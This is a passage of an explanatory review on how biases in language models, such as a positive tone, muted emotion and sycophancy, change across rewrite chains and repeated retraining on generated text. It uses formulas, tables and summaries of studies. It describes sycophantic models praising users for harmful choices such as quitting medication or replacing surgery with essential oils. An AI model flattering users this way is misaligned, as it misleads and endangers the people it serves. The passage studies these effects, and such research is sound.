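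A resting point can also be an average that few texts score near. With both Llama models, the positivity scores separated into two clusters. If half the texts ended near 0.9 and half near −0.7, the average would be about 0.1.

*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes a related effect in people, whose weak learning biases can add up when each person learns from the previous one's output. The models in the telephone game did not learn between steps, so any build-up was only in the text.

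### Open-ended tasks and the role of tuning

Positivity had a higher resting point in chains that continued a text or took inspiration from it than in chains that rephrased it, with 95% credible intervals for the difference between about 0.1 and 0.5. The pull toward the resting point was strongest for continuing and weakest for rephrasing. Because these tasks differ in several ways, the team also had Llama 3 8B write new texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again meant a stronger pull on everything except length.

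Writing a simulated dialogue is more like continuing a text than rephrasing one, so it should allow this effect to be strong. Strict instructions can hide the effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make chains look more faithful than they would be without that instruction.

Toxicity converged faster than positivity. Its scores soon gathered in a narrow band near zero, and the strength of its pull was 0.13 to 0.36 higher than for positivity. This matches the Vietnam comment, which lost its insults even in the rephrasing chain but became warm only in the other two.

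A model's first output was a poor guide to later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. A developer who chose a model for long simulated dialogues by its first reply could therefore choose the wrong one. Mixing models doesn't reliably limit these changes. Chains that alternated between the two models often settled between the points where each settled alone, but not always. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) translated texts back and forth between languages and found that adding more languages or models often increased the distortion.

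Perez and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity, but there was no clear difference in the level of positivity at which the chains settled. This weakens the claim that tuning causes agreeable bias. If base models' chains end up about as positive as tuned models' chains, some of the positive tone must have an earlier source, such as their pretraining text. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may already have filtered that text in ways that favour what people like.

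The result narrows the claim but doesn't refute it. Other comparisons of base and tuned models found that tuning increased agreement with users' opinions and made simulated users write less like people, and a tone score measures neither effect. The comparison was also small, and finding no difference in two models is weak evidence that none exists. A base model may also treat an instruction to rephrase as text to continue, so the base and tuned versions may not have been doing quite the same task.

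The experiment had no human chains either, so its positive resting points don't show that the models were more positive than people would have been.

### Chains that keep the bad news

An earlier experiment with similar chains, using material already tested on people, found a preference for negative content. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarise a story, summarise its own summary, and then summarise the result, with five runs for each experiment. They used the January 2023 version, which was already instruction-tuned.

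In one story, a girl flies to Australia. Some details are unpleasant, such as a man near her with a nasty cold, and others are pleasant, such as her move to business class. ChatGPT kept negative details at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than positive ones. Other details are ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her, and ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively. In a different test, it kept a warning that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles but tended to drop neutral facts and milder complaints.

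ChatGPT showed the same preferences as people had in the original studies. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the preference came from its training text, which contains a lot of bad news because people pass it on. They also found that most of the change happened in the first summary, after which the story was fairly stable. The chains are therefore mainly evidence of a bias in summarising once, though three steps leave little room for a slow build-up.

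These results contradict the telephone game less than they seem to. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter text, so ChatGPT mostly deleted things, whereas a model that continues a text has to add something. The two studies also measured different things. Suppose a model summarises the quarrel over the kettle as "A customer was politely refused a refund." Counting the surviving details would show that the bad news was kept, even though scoring the tone would show that the anger was lost.

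*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* offers a similar explanation. In that study, 1,068 people rated the emotions in retellings by people and by ChatGPT, and the emotions stayed stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had tracked only what survived from the original, whereas these raters also considered what the retellers had invented. People and ChatGPT may both keep certain negative details while adding new material that keeps the overall emotion stable.

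### A hundred steps with a newer model

Perez and colleagues' chains used models from 2023 and 2024. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with the more recent Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, a fresh copy of the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each text went through 100 runs. In practice, the task resembled summarising, since a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words.

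The emotion experiment used five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to a new city. The facts were the same in all five, but the tone ranged from flat to overwhelmed with excitement. Another model rated the emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Version of the post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
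| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All five versions became calmer, and the two most emotional ones lost over three points each. These posts were about good news, so the chain muted enthusiasm too. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that it muted morally charged negative emotions particularly strongly, and these presumably include the anger of a customer who feels cheated. A quarrel passed along such a chain would look more agreeable because its anger had faded, even if no one became warmer.

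The resting-point formula fails for the figures in the table. A straight line through the five pairs has $I \approx 0.29$ and $s \approx 0.46$, so the resting point would be about 0.54, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The high-intensity post also ended up calmer than the medium one.

The formula fits much better for certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely sure, with certainty scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. All ended close to 4.4. The gap between the five most hesitant versions and the five most confident fell from 3.06 to 0.25, which corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.08.

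Repeated generation removed much of the disagreement. One text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data, and after 100 steps an average of 0.91 remained. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so a change of wording alone could have lowered the count. But the share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off also fell, from 100% to 59%. Later texts tended to present views as parts of a framework rather than as positions that people held.

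The news article, about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, changed in a similar way. The city's name and the cost usually survived, but quotations, claims and hedges had half-lives of only one to three steps. A councilman's objections consisted mostly of these, so a reader of the last version could easily think nobody had opposed the plan, even though the councilman hadn't changed his mind.

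However, the chains showed little sign of favouring approval. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used texts with arguments for and against allowing apartment buildings in a neighbourhood, or letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. About 19% of the content of the arguments in favour survived, and 20% of the content of those against. Persuasiveness mattered more, as 25% of the content of strong arguments survived, compared with 14% for weak ones. A model trained on such summaries might learn to leave disputes out, but they would not obviously teach it to take the user's side.

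## When retraining on generated text should increase a bias

Unlike a chain of rewrites, retraining changes the model itself, because the second model learns from the first model's writing. Whether this increases the bias depends mostly on what happens to the text before the second model is trained on it.

### A simple model of the kettle scene

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Let $p$ be the share of generated scenes in which the customer accepts the clerk's refusal. People accept in 40% of cases, while customers in the first model's scenes accept in 60%. In each round, the current model writes a batch of scenes, and the next model is trained only on that batch.

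If every model reproduces its batch exactly, $p$ stays at 60% on average. A single series will still drift, because a batch of $N$ scenes rarely contains exactly 60% acceptances and the next model copies the accident. After $t$ rounds, the standard deviation of $p$ across many such series is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^t\right]}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting share. With a thousand scenes per round, that is 1.5 percentage points after one round and 4.9 after ten. With a million scenes, it is only 0.15 points after ten. Given enough rounds, every series ends up with customers who always accept or customers who always argue, and then can't change any more. Since the average never moves, 60% of the series end with universal acceptance.

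Models often favour likely words when they write, for instance because someone has lowered the temperature. If there were only two possible replies, a temperature of $T$ would raise the odds of acceptance to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a temperature of 0.8, $p$ rises from 60% to 62.4% in one round and to 72.9% in four. From a start of 40%, it falls to 27.1% in four rounds. Favouring likely replies makes the majority reply more common, so it makes customers more agreeable only if most of them already accept.

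When accepting and arguing replies can each be worded in many ways, a low temperature favors the most likely individual replies, which may not belong to the more common kind. Suppose six accepting replies have a probability of 10% each and two arguing replies have 20% each. Acceptance starts at 60%, but a temperature of 0.5 would reduce it to 43% because each arguing reply is more likely than any accepting one. A low temperature could also make agreement more common when it starts as a minority, if a model's agreeable customers nearly all say "That makes total sense" while its angry customers each use different wording.

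Selection doesn't need a majority. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the scenes where the customer accepts and 60% of those where the customer argues. It multiplies the odds of acceptance by $f = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, which gives

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{f\,p_t}{1+(f-1)\,p_t}$$

The share rises from 60% to 69.2% after one round, the same increase as in the earlier example of preference training, and then to 77.1%, 83.5% and 88.4% over the next three. Starting from 40%, it would reach 50% after one round and 60% after two. Even a filter that keeps only completed tasks would have the same effect if simulated customers who accept what they're told finish 75% of their tasks and those who argue finish 50%.

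Now let a share $a$ of each round's training text be generated and filtered, and the rest human:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_{\mathrm{human}} + a\,\frac{f\,p_t}{1+(f-1)\,p_t}$$

With half of each kind, $p$ stops changing when

$$p = 0.2 + \frac{0.75\,p}{1+0.5\,p}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1+0.5p$ and collecting terms gives $p^2 + 0.3p - 0.4 = 0$, or $(p-0.5)(p+0.8)=0$. The only possible share is 50%.

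| Round | Exact imitation (average) | Temperature 0.8 | Selection | Selection, half human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 60% | 65.3% | 77.1% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.8% | 83.5% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 60% | 72.9% | 88.4% | 50.5% |

At 50%, the customers are still more agreeable than people but less agreeable than the first model's customers, so there is no amplification in this series. If the first model had matched people at 40%, the same training would have raised the rate to 50%, which would be amplification. The same filter and mixture can therefore make a bias grow or shrink, depending on the first model's rate.

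The resting level rises quickly as the share of human text falls, from 65.5% with a quarter human text to 83.6% with a tenth. A bias that starts at 60% grows whenever human text makes up less than about 32% of the mixture. Without the filter, if the model imitated its training data exactly, any steady supply of human text would eventually bring $p$ back to 40%.

### A limit for models that reproduce their data

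Real models don't learn a share exactly, and developers rarely discard their old data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) accounted for both in *Data Feedback Loops*. Their training set starts with human examples. Each round adds $m$ new human examples and $k$ examples with answers from the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

They call a training method consistently calibrated, with error $\delta$, if a model's answers differ from its training data by at most $\delta$ in some average quantity, such as the share of toxic replies. This has to hold whatever the answers in the data are. If the error doesn't increase as the data grow, the model's distance from the human level never exceeds

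$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow.

Let $D$ be the distance between the training data and human text once that distance has stopped growing. A model trained on those data can be off by $D+\delta$, and its answers make up $k/(m+k)$ of every new batch. The distance therefore stops growing when $D = \frac{k}{m+k}(D+\delta)$, which gives $D = k\delta/m$. Adding the model's own error $\delta$ gives the limit, $\frac{m+k}{m}\delta$. If $\delta$ is 2 points, the limit is 4 points when half of the new examples come from the model and 10 when four fifths do, and there is no limit when all of them do.

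The kettle example comes very close to this limit. If the filter counts as part of the model, the model adds about 10 points to the share of acceptances. Half of the text is human, so the limit is about 20 points. The filtered scenes settle at 60%, which is 20 points above the human share.

How a model picks its answers largely determines $\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that show two nurses for every doctor, where nothing in the pictures tells the two apart. A model that always chooses the most likely label calls everyone a nurse. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability calls two thirds of the people nurses, so the next training set keeps the same ratio.

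In their three experiments, the bias grew most where the first model's outputs already differed widely from its training data. An image classifier trained on a set with 50% dogs labelled only 0.8 percentage points more images as dogs after 90 rounds, although the model had labelled 80% of the new examples. The second task was to describe what people in photographs were doing. For activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, rising to 97% after 16 rounds. For activities with mostly male labels, the share of "female" predictions fell below 10%. The loop exaggerated whichever gender was already the majority for an activity, as a low temperature does with the more common of the two kettle replies.

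The text experiment used GPT-2 small, an early base model. In each round, the researchers trained a fresh copy to finish sentences from a collection chosen to include toxic ones, and the model wrote 80% of the new endings. They compared nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely ones (here, those that together make up 90% of the probability), with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole.

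In the human data, 23% of the endings were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. After 13 rounds, the toxic share was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search. This is the closest of the three results to agreeable bias, because with beam search a model that was already less toxic than the human data became even less toxic. The drop was small, though, and toxicity is only one way of being disagreeable.

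Beam search also damaged the text. The average number of quotation marks per ending rose from 2.5 to 5.7, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. Part of the drop in toxicity may therefore have come from repetitive endings that contained less potentially offensive content. The increase in quotation marks also exceeded the calculated limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated $\delta$ from the first model's error, which can underestimate it, and they had no guarantee that a language model using beam search is calibrated.

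To test their explanation, they trained the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that such models behave more like samplers. Even with beam search, the final model used only 0.8 quotation marks per ending, which supports the explanation. But few developers would want the model, because it also became much worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data, up from 11%.

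Real training departs from the assumptions in several ways. The guarantee requires prompts that never change, but in a simulated dialogue the model writes both sides and so changes the prompts as well as the replies. It also assumes that new human text stays as it was before the models arrived, which is false if people pick up the models' habits. Taori and Hashimoto leave selection by users to future work. The most serious problem is calibration, because preference training deliberately moves a model away from the balance in its imitation data. An assistant's $\delta$ may therefore be large even if the model would have copied the data faithfully without preference training.

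### When preference training adds up

In the ideal case, one round of preference training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results. Suppose a second round starts from the model that the first round produced, uses the same reward, and penalises distance from that new starting point. Writing $\pi_0$ for the original model and $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ for the rescaling constants,

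$$\pi_2(y) = \frac{\pi_1(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z_2} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{2\beta r(y)}}{Z_1 Z_2}$$

and after $n$ rounds,

$$\pi_n(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\beta r(y)}}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

The constants are the same for every response, so they don't affect the odds. If accepting customers earn an extra reward $d$, $n$ rounds multiply the odds of acceptance by $e^{n\beta d}$, so four rounds with a slight preference have the same effect as one round with a preference four times as strong. With $e^{\beta d} = 1.5$, four rounds raise the share from 60% to 88.4%, the same increase the filter produced.

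If each round instead starts again from $\pi_0$, every round produces $\pi_0 e^{\beta r}/Z_1$, and the share stays at 69.2%. In the ideal case, developers could continue from the latest weights and still get 69.2%, as long as the penalty kept measuring distance from the original model. Real training stops short of the ideal result, so the starting weights also matter.

Restarting stops the bias from accumulating only if nothing else passes it on. A restarted model that first imitates its predecessor's text picks up the predecessor's bias before preference training begins. The reward may also change between rounds, in which case the exponents add up to $\beta(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n)$. If raters prefer polite customers for two rounds and then prefer arguments just as strongly in the third, the share falls back from 77.1% to 69.2%.

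Accumulation doesn't even require a preference-training stage. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when users pick a favourite from several outputs and the next model simply imitates the favourites. Their example is an image generator that offers four pictures, of which the user enlarges one. They assume that the chance of picking candidate $x_k$ out of $K$ is

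$$P(x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

As $K$ increases, a round of picking and imitating approaches multiplication by $e^r$. Many rounds then amount to preference training with a strength equal to the number of rounds. With fewer candidates, the effect is weaker but still substantial. In the kettle example, one round of choosing between two scenes raises acceptance from 60% to 64.8%, and choosing among four raises it to 67.1%. The upper limit is 69.2%. Developers who collect only the chatbot answers that users liked enough to post could therefore be doing preference training without intending to.

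Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of $e^r$ keeps rising, by an amount that depends on how much $e^r$ varies among the current outputs. The average stops rising only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. Mixing in human data prevents this collapse, but the average still ends up higher than in the human data, just as the customers settled at 50% rather than 40%. Experiments with images show the same tendency. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model retrained on preferred pictures produced more and more aeroplanes, the class ranked highest in the simulated preferences.

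These proofs assume that the model can learn any distribution perfectly and that users' tastes never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption. It assumes instead that users' preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output after every round. If all the training data are generated, whatever starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes eventually displaces everything else. People who had grown used to polite customers would keep choosing polite scenes, and the next model would write more of them.

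With enough human data, the same system settles at one level regardless of where it began, but that may take a lot of human data. The proof limits how far a change in one model can carry over to the next, but only to a factor of at least 6. A guarantee based on that factor alone would require generated text to be less than a sixth of the training data. Mixtures with more generated text may also settle, as the simple kettle model does. The assumption about taste may also be wrong, since people sometimes tire of what they see too often.

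### What each new model expects

Restarting from the same model each round stops the rewards from adding up, but that model's existing tendencies then influence the result every round. Researchers on human language have studied this process for decades as iterated learning, in which each person learns from the output of someone who learned the same way.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads. Each learner has a prior, $P(h)$, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any data. It then sees data $d$ from its predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule:

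$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner picks a hypothesis at random with these updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If the hypotheses in one generation already follow the prior, the data have the distribution $P(d)$, and the chance that the next learner picks $h$ is

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

So once the distribution of hypotheses matches the prior, it stays that way. A chain converges to the prior from any starting point if it can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle between them.

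Suppose customers in the kettle scene accept either 80% of refusals (the agreeable hypothesis) or 20% (the difficult one). Each learner sees two scenes and has a prior of 70% for the agreeable hypothesis. If the first learner is certain that customers are difficult, the probability of the agreeable hypothesis over the next three generations is 34%, 52% and 61%, and it keeps rising towards 70%. It would fall towards 70% if the chain began with agreeable customers. Showing each learner more scenes slows the convergence but doesn't change the limit.

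A small bias can become a large one if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis. Two scenes that point in opposite directions cancel out, leaving the learner to follow its prior, so it adopts the hypothesis that customers are difficult only after two arguments in a row. In the long run, learners adopt the agreeable hypothesis 90% of the time, and they would do so even if its prior were only 51%. Learners who sample a hypothesis instead end up with the bias they started with.

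Smith (2009) showed in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* that learning from several predecessors at once can have a similar effect. Suppose learners see three utterances, each from a random member of the previous generation, and must settle on one of two languages. If their prior for the first language is 60% and both languages are equally common at the start, about 98% of the population ends up using the first. If fewer than about 45% use it at the start, the second language becomes dominant despite the prior. Web text also comes from many sources, but the comparison is inexact because a language model doesn't have to settle on one kind of customer and can learn that some accept and others argue.

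Language models drift towards something like a prior when they learn from examples in the prompt. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to estimate the chance of heads. A program then used the estimate to generate ten new flips for the next step. Each chain ran for 12 steps, starting from a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but most ended near 0 or 100%. Earlier experiments with people produced a similar pattern.

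GPT-4's weights didn't change in this experiment, and Zhu and Griffiths warn that retrained networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Still, if the theory roughly holds, the direction of the drift depends on the model each round starts from. Starting from an instruction-tuned model that predicts agreeable customers would make the text more agreeable over successive rounds, while starting from a base model that predicts more arguments would make it less agreeable, even if the training text was too polite.

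Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory directly to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that if each learner chooses the most probable hypothesis, a long enough series of learners settles on a peak of the prior. An "interaction phase" between learning and teaching rules out hypotheses that fail some task, so the series settles on a peak among those that remain. Filters, rankings and user feedback would all count as interaction.

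In one experiment, models had to work out which of several objects switched on a light. The researchers named one object "screen" and added a sentence about turning the screen off to the prompt, which made the models expect it to be off. The eight original examples fitted either answer, on or off. After repeated rounds without a check, an older version of GPT-3.5 produced rules that fitted only 4.8 of the eight examples on average, and 70% of the series ended with the screen off. When a program checked the rules against the examples, they fitted 7.7 on average, but 80% of the series still ended with the screen off. The check improved how well the rules fitted the examples but did not correct the expectation about the screen. The filter for completed tasks in *WRIT* has the same limitation.

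In another experiment, a model invented acronyms using its own earlier ones as examples. When 10 of the 20 original acronyms were common words, 96% were common words by the end. When a filter let through only uncommon ones, the share stayed at 50%. Results varied considerably between runs. As in the other tasks so far, the model's weights stayed fixed.

Only the last test involved retraining. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote several answers, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and the best and worst became the training pair. The answers grew longer over the rounds and ended up much longer than those from the imitation-trained model or ordinary RLHF. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without reducing helpfulness, but a stronger preference for brevity did make the answers less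 helpful.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical training violates several of their assumptions. Real filters re-rank texts instead of strictly ruling hypotheses out, and developers usually stop training before a model has fully learned its data. The proof also requires every learner to have the same prior. The researchers relaxed this requirement in the prompt-based tasks by alternating between models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and the same tendencies appeared. Continuing each round from the last model's weights departs further from the assumption, because the prior then changes between rounds.

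The length result fits the theory, but selection could explain it without a prior. If the ranking model slightly preferred long answers, repeated selection would make them longer each round, as with the kettle filter. Growth slowed when the ranking model got a new instruction, which suggests that selection caused at least part of it. To separate the effect of selection from that of a prior, someone would have to repeat the series with winners picked at random and see whether the answers still got longer.

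## What retraining experiments have found

Ren and colleagues' model learned to write longer answers over repeated rounds of training, which is not a change in attitude. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing agreeable bias in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, and trained each new model on the previous model's output. In most cases, repeating the training had no further effect, which is what "idempotent" means. The exception was one kind of preference training, which made traits stronger with each round.

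### Seven implanted traits

The team first trained an ordinary model on a small set of examples that another model had written to display a trait strongly. This seed model wrote new answers, the team trained the next model on them, and the cycle repeated. The traits were sycophancy, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, hopelessness, cynicism about people, risky financial advice, and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares.

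In one of the sycophancy examples, a user has decided to replace all their books with rocks, and the model calls this a "genius move" and praises the user's understanding of life. Such answers combine agreement with praise, so the experiment can't separate the two.

Each trait had 12 test questions. Those for sycophancy included a user who had stopped taking medication after feeling better and wanted the model to approve. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 1 to 100 for the trait, and again for coherence. The team counted a series as amplification if

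$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,(s_j - s_{\mathrm{seed}}) \ge 15$$

where $s_j$ is the average trait score after round $j$ and $s_{\mathrm{seed}}$ is the seed model's score. In other words, the score had to be at least 15 points above the seed model's in round four or later.

The team chose a threshold of 15 points to stay above the ordinary variation between runs, but this also misses slow growth. A trait that climbs from 40 to 52 over four rounds doesn't count, and a seed model that already scores above 85 can't qualify. But one high score in any late round is enough, so a longer series has more chances to qualify by luck.

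### Imitation mostly kept or weakened the traits

In the main imitation experiments, traits usually stayed level or faded. Every model started from the original weights, so a trait could pass to the next model only through the generated text. The models answered single questions about work, health and other personal matters, and nobody filtered the answers.

The few cases of growth depended on small differences in setup. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by round six. Larger batches made the results steadier but didn't produce growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the score for the mystical tone hardly changed, and in other runs the tone lasted at least 20 rounds.

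Chance could produce this pattern, since a trait's frequency drifts in small batches even when copying is exact. If half the answers show a trait at first, the standard deviation of that share after six rounds is 21 percentage points with 30 answers per round, but only 4 points with 1,000. The comparison is rough because real traits vary in strength and real models copy imperfectly, but it suggests that some of the amplified series resulted from chance in small samples.

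The team also trained models on free-form documents, to imitate generated web text entering the data for base models. The models continued openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". The trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 series: five with the mystical tone, five with pessimism about NVIDIA and two with risky financial advice. In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. The growth was still less fragile than with chat answers, since some of these cases continued to show it after the team changed the batch size or learning rate.

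### How often sycophancy grew

Before any seeding, Qwen3-4B scored about 23 for sycophancy and Llama 3.3 70B about 20. Some seeded series of both models became much more sycophantic under imitation training. Roe and colleagues reran one of these series ten times from the same seed model, changing only the random seeds for the later rounds, and sycophancy amplified in five of the reruns. When they also retrained the seed model, sycophancy amplified in none.

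Five out of ten overstates how often this happens, since the count was still five across 40 such reruns in several settings. The team also chose which series to rerun because they had amplified once, and results that occur by chance tend not to repeat.

The zero is weak evidence about whether sycophancy grows once a model has it, because a retrained seed model could easily miss the trait and leave the later rounds with nothing to strengthen. In one calibration, 14 seed examples brought the sycophancy score to 20, 16 brought it to 60 and 18 brought it to 80. The reruns therefore show that a handful of examples does not reliably make a model sycophantic. Hopelessness had the same problem, amplifying in 20 of 30 reruns from the original seed models and in none of 30 with retrained ones.

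In the same calibration, the smallest seed set had two examples. That was enough to pass a threshold of 5, which the ordinary models already exceeded, so a model seeded with two examples was probably close to an ordinary one. The growth that the team reports came from sets of 16 to 26 examples, so nearly ordinary models apparently didn't become more sycophantic when trained on their own outputs.

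### The cost in coherence

When a trait grew under imitation training, the text usually became incoherent. In one series, superstitious optimism reached almost the maximum score, but by then the answers were mostly lucky emojis. Where hopelessness grew, the answers repeated apologies or echoed the question. A judge can give such text a high score for the trait, although no user would recognise it as an attitude.

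Repetition can also distort perplexity, the usual measure of language quality. A model that has just written the same apology ten times will easily predict the eleventh, which lowers its perplexity. Roe and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity on short blocks of text without the preceding words.

They argue that this trade-off protects against runaway traits, because a model would stop working properly before it became extremely biased. This argument is reasonable for emojis but less so for sycophancy. The amplified sycophantic models fell into a template, telling users "You're not just X, you're Y", but their answers stayed fluent on the surface. The models praised people for maxing out credit cards or replacing surgery with essential oils and never advised against it, which someone checking only for broken text could miss.

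These loops also didn't remove incoherent answers. If developers discarded those answers before each round, the model might keep working while the trait continued to grow. Roe and colleagues didn't test this.

### Always preferring the newer model

The preference experiments used DPO on Qwen3-4B. In each round, the previous model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. The team meant this to represent users who always prefer the latest model. Training then continued from the previous model's weights.

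Under these conditions, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly in most settings, cynicism grew moderately, and risky financial advice barely increased. The first round of DPO had left the scores close to the original model's, so the growth began from a difference the judge could hardly detect. The result is therefore more relevant to mild biases than the imitation experiments are, since those often began with a strong trait.

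A simple calculation shows how a small difference can grow. Let $g_j$ be the log-odds of a trait in the model after round $j$, minus the log-odds in the original model. Suppose a round of DPO moves the log-odds by a fraction $c$ of the difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. With continued and restarted training respectively,

$$g_j = (1+c)\,g_{j-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_j = c\,g_{j-1}$$

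If $c$ is 0.5, continued training multiplies the difference by 1.5 every round, while restarting halves it. If the original model shows a trait in 50% of its answers and the first retrained model shows it in 52%, six more rounds of continued training would raise the rate to 71%, while six more rounds with restarts would return it to 50%.

Restarting removed most of the growth in the experiment. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of answers per round, and even there the score stopped rising after the second round. In the calculation, restarted training amplifies a trait only if $c$ is greater than 1, which is more likely when each round trains the model harder. The calculation doesn't explain why the growth stopped so soon.

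Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification from continued training alone, when they trained a single model on its own documents without restarting. Results for hopelessness under imitation training were similar with and without restarts. The growth in the DPO experiments came from carrying the weights forward while repeatedly rewarding the difference from the original model.

The experiment's DPO runs covered four traits, but not sycophancy. Nobody judged the answers, since the label depended only on which model had written them. Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate for growth because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. That preference depends on the kind of agreeableness, as people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose the gushing answer only about half the time.

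These runs were the most worrying for coherence. The judge's scores stayed fairly high in most of them, although sentences became much shorter by round four. The number of plausible options for each next word initially rose along with the trait, so the models weren't just repeating one phrase. That number fell only in the three runs where coherence also dropped sharply.

### Biases that the models already had

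Restarting from the original model removes an implanted trait because the original never had it, but any agreeable bias already in the original will remain. Three other experiments tracked tendencies that nobody had implanted, and at least one tendency grew in each experiment.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on text it had generated. They measured the political slant of each model's continuations of US political news passages, and it moved further to the right over the rounds. The abstract doesn't specify whether each model restarted from the original GPT-2, and it doesn't mention any selection of the generated text.

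In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported that two of their three mitigation strategies reduced both the bias and model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on generated text. In the later version, the bias kept growing even when a strategy prevented collapse. They also found that different groups of neurons were responsible for the two effects. A model could therefore become more biased while its text still seemed coherent, which makes declining coherence a less reliable sign of growing bias.

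If training continues from the previous model, some of the drift may come from the extra training rather than the generated text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a control for this, in which a second series starts from the same model and gets the same amount of training, but on fresh human text every round. The difference between the two series is then the effect of the generated text.

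*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) included a similar control and compared continued training with restarted training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 28,000 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote biographies for the next round, either by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human biography or by following three complete examples. The researchers didn't filter the model's biographies.

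They then tested how well each model identified people's professions from human-written biographies it hadn't trained on. The bias score is higher when accuracy differs more between men and women in the same profession, for example when the model recognises female nurses more reliably than male ones.

| Round | Continued, human openings | Restarted, human openings | Continued, three examples | Restarted, three examples |
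|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

With repeated training on human text alone, the score stayed between about 11 and 13, so the generated text probably caused most of the increase. Much of the increase came in the first round. In the restarted series with human openings, the score immediately rose by more than four points and then fluctuated without a clear trend, which looks more like a one-time distortion from copying than a bias that builds up.

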